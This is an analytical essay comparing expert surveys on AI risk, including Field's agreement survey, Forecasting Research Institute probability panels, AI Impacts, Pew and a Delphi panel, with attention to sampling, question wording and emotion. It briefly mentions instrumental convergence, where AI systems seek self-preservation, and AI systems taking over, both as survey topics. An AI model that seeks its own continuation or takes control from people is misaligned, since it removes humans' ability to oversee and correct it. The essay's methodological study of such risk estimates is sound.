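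AI safety researchers and people in industry also differed less on the statement about concern than on whether the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest agreement, safety researchers averaged 4.71 on the statement about concern and people in industry averaged 3.71. On whether the risks are overstated, the gap was twice as large, with averages of 1.57 and 3.57. But the safety researchers' averages are all consistent with a group of only seven people, and the industry averages with a group of 14.

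Field attributes much of the disagreement to whether experts think of AI as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. Experts who knew less about AI safety research were also less concerned. 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation, or had only heard the name. Those more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who are already concerned may be more likely to read about AI safety, so the correlation doesn't show that ignorance causes scepticism.

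The survey included something close to a test of how emotion affects AI experts. Field randomly assigned them to read one of four texts and had them rate the statements before and after reading. One text was an emotional account of AI's near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the emotional text and the magazine article had similar effects.

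This might mean that experts resist emotional writing about their own field. One respondent, asked what was wrong with the reading, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. With ratings this varied, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Looking at each person's change would help, but probably not enough to detect an effect of the size the mood experiments suggest. Field didn't measure how the texts made people feel or ask them for probabilities afterwards.

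### Forecasts of AI disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports probabilities for several kinds of harm from the same panel. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. For some questions, it asked them to assume either slow or rapid AI progress until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

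| Outcome | Deadline | AI progress assumed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | none specified | 62% |
| At least two more of the ten largest economies become authoritarian | 2040 | rapid | about 25% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | rapid | 5% |
| The same catastrophe | 2050 | slow | 1% |

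Part of this order is inevitable, because an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity can't be more likely than one that kills at least 50 people. When a survey asks about mild and extreme versions of the same harm, the mild version will always rank at least as high by probability, but asking about worry may well reverse the order.

The experts also said where they expected the smaller disasters to come from. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer still mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

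This differs from the UCL ranking, where malicious use came first and AI's unreliability (the closest category to infrastructure errors) received 4.0%, and from the Delphi panel's concerns, where weapons and cyberattacks led. Perhaps people worry more about an attacker than about a software fault that would kill as many people. The 50-death threshold could also explain the difference, because ordinary accidents can reach it, while someone worrying about weapons may imagine far more deaths. The forecasters could therefore have judged both risks correctly and still ranked them differently.

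The public gave the smaller disaster a 35% chance, well below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. Yet in Pew's survey, the public was much more likely than AI experts to feel more concerned than excited. If concern simply raised people's probability estimates, the public's should have been higher. The two surveys were separate, and Pew's experts may have felt less concerned mainly because they expected larger benefits. Still, a group's concern doesn't show that it thinks disasters are likely.

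### How bad is a catastrophe?

Experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took further measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. These estimates covered AI as a whole, so they should have been higher than the Delphi panel's estimate for any one risk, but they were at least ten times lower than its estimates for those 18 risks.

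The definitions explain much of this. For the Delphi panel, a catastrophe was an outcome such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The institute asked about catastrophes that killed more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A pandemic that killed 20 million people or fraud that caused $100 billion in losses would count only for the Delphi panel.

The definition can't explain everything. The institute's question about the smaller disaster used the same $100 billion threshold as the Delphi study and a far lower one for deaths, so the answers should have been higher. The experts gave the event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, which is lower than the 21.5% chance the Delphi panel gave to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone.

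The Delphi panel, which included some self-nominated members, may have been more pessimistic. It also assumed no new safety measures and could count losses that built up over five years, whereas the institute asked about an event. The answer format may have mattered too, because people who have to divide 100 points among five levels of harm may give every level at least a few.

The institute's 2022 tournament defined existential catastrophe much more strictly, as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) repeats a figure from The Economist, published before the tournament's own report, that the median AI expert gave this a 3.9% chance of happening because of AI by 2100. This is higher than the 2% that the 2026 panel gave for a much less severe outcome, the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the panel's figure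 was 10%. So the assumed pace of progress can affect forecasts as much as the number of deaths the question specifies.

AI Impacts was also concerned about the quality of the tournament's sample. The organisers had invited Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the researchers behind the AI Impacts survey, to take part as an AI expert, although he was not one. This is a reason to check how the organisers chose participants, though one mistaken invitation doesn't show that many of them lacked expertise.

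Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100. Its forecasters also answered questions with earlier deadlines, and their accuracy on those would show how well they understand the pace of AI progress. It would be weaker evidence of how well they judge extinction risk, since a person could predict AI's abilities correctly and still misjudge whether AI will kill everyone.

### The same kind of question, different people

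In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending a summit on the subject estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They had agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median AI researcher gave 5% for a similar outcome within a hundred years.

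The lowest answer among the 59 was 5%, the same figure the typical AI researcher gave. People who think extinction is likely have more reason to build a career around preventing it, and organisers of such an event have more reason to invite them. Both kinds of selection would raise the median even if the summit did not change anyone's views.

Some of the gap comes from the questions, which covered extinction from any cause for the safety leaders but only extinction from AI for the AI researchers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid. If the same share applied to the safety leaders, their median for AI alone would be about 17%, still more than three times the researchers' 5%.

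Researchers may also have become more pessimistic as AI advanced considerably between the two surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents newer results in the series, from 2024, and its subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the median had stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, when AI also improved dramatically, so time alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference. The median of about 50% in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is another example of how high the answers can be when people choose to attend an event about extinction.

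So the choice of whom to survey can plausibly change the estimated probability by a factor of three or more on its own. Emotion may be part of the reason, if people who find extinction frightening are drawn to the field. But arguments may also have persuaded them, and the fear may have followed.

When asked which problems should receive more or fewer resources, about 73% of the safety leaders wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less work on preventing AI systems themselves from taking over. They didn't necessarily think a takeover by people was more likely. One said they had answered mainly according to which problems seemed most neglected, and extra money may do less good on a danger that already receives a lot of attention, even if that danger is more likely. Before answering,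 some had also read essays for the summit that argued for more work on human takeovers.

### The surveys side by side

The table summarises the main surveys. A dash means the survey did not produce a ranking of AI risks from that question. For the safety leaders, the last column shows what they most wanted to receive more resources.

| Question type | Sample | Date | Horizon | Top risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
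| Nomination, in their own words | 3,718 authors of AI preprints (UCL) | June–July 2024 | none | Malicious use |
| Possible harms, ticked on a list | Authors of AI preprints (UCL) | June–July 2024 | none | Misinformation |
| Deserved concern | 1,345 authors at leading AI venues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 30 years | False information |
| Probability of extinction or similar | About 2,600 authors at leading AI venues (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | 100 years or none | – |
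| Feelings about AI overall | 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | published 2025 | none | – |
| Agreement with statements | 111 AI experts (Field) | published 2025 | none | – |
| Nomination of up to three risks | AI risk specialists (Delphi panel) | September–November 2025 | 5 years | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Probability of each level of harm | AI risk specialists (Delphi panel) | September–November 2025 | 5 years | Dangerous capabilities |
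| Probability of a major harm event | AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute panel) | May–June 2026 | to 2050 | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks |
| Probability of near-extinction from AI | AI experts (2022 tournament) | 2022 | to 2100 | – |
| Probability of extinction, and priorities for resources | 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | to 2100 for extinction | People using AI to seize power |

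The differences between the worry rows and the probability rows can't be reliably attributed to asking about fear. The probability questions about extinction did not cover misinformation or cyberattacks, so their answers can't be used to rank extinction against those risks. The rows that name a top risk mostly come from different people, who were asked about different lists of risks over different periods.

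The Delphi rows come closest to a fair comparison because they use the same panel, list of risks and five-year period. However, only specialists in each risk rated its severity. The same respondents answered both questions in the UCL rows, but they weren't asked for a probability in either.

Comparing the surveys by date can't show a trend either, because the surveyors changed the samples and the questions while AI became far more capable. To find out whether experts have become more worried, a surveyor would have to ask the same kind of sample the same question again, as AI Impacts has done with extinction.

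Pew's question was the only one in the table that asked directly about feelings, and it covered AI as a whole. None of the surveys recorded how frightening, vivid or distant each risk seemed to the people who ranked it, so even comparing two rows that differed only in the question asked would not show what role emotion played.
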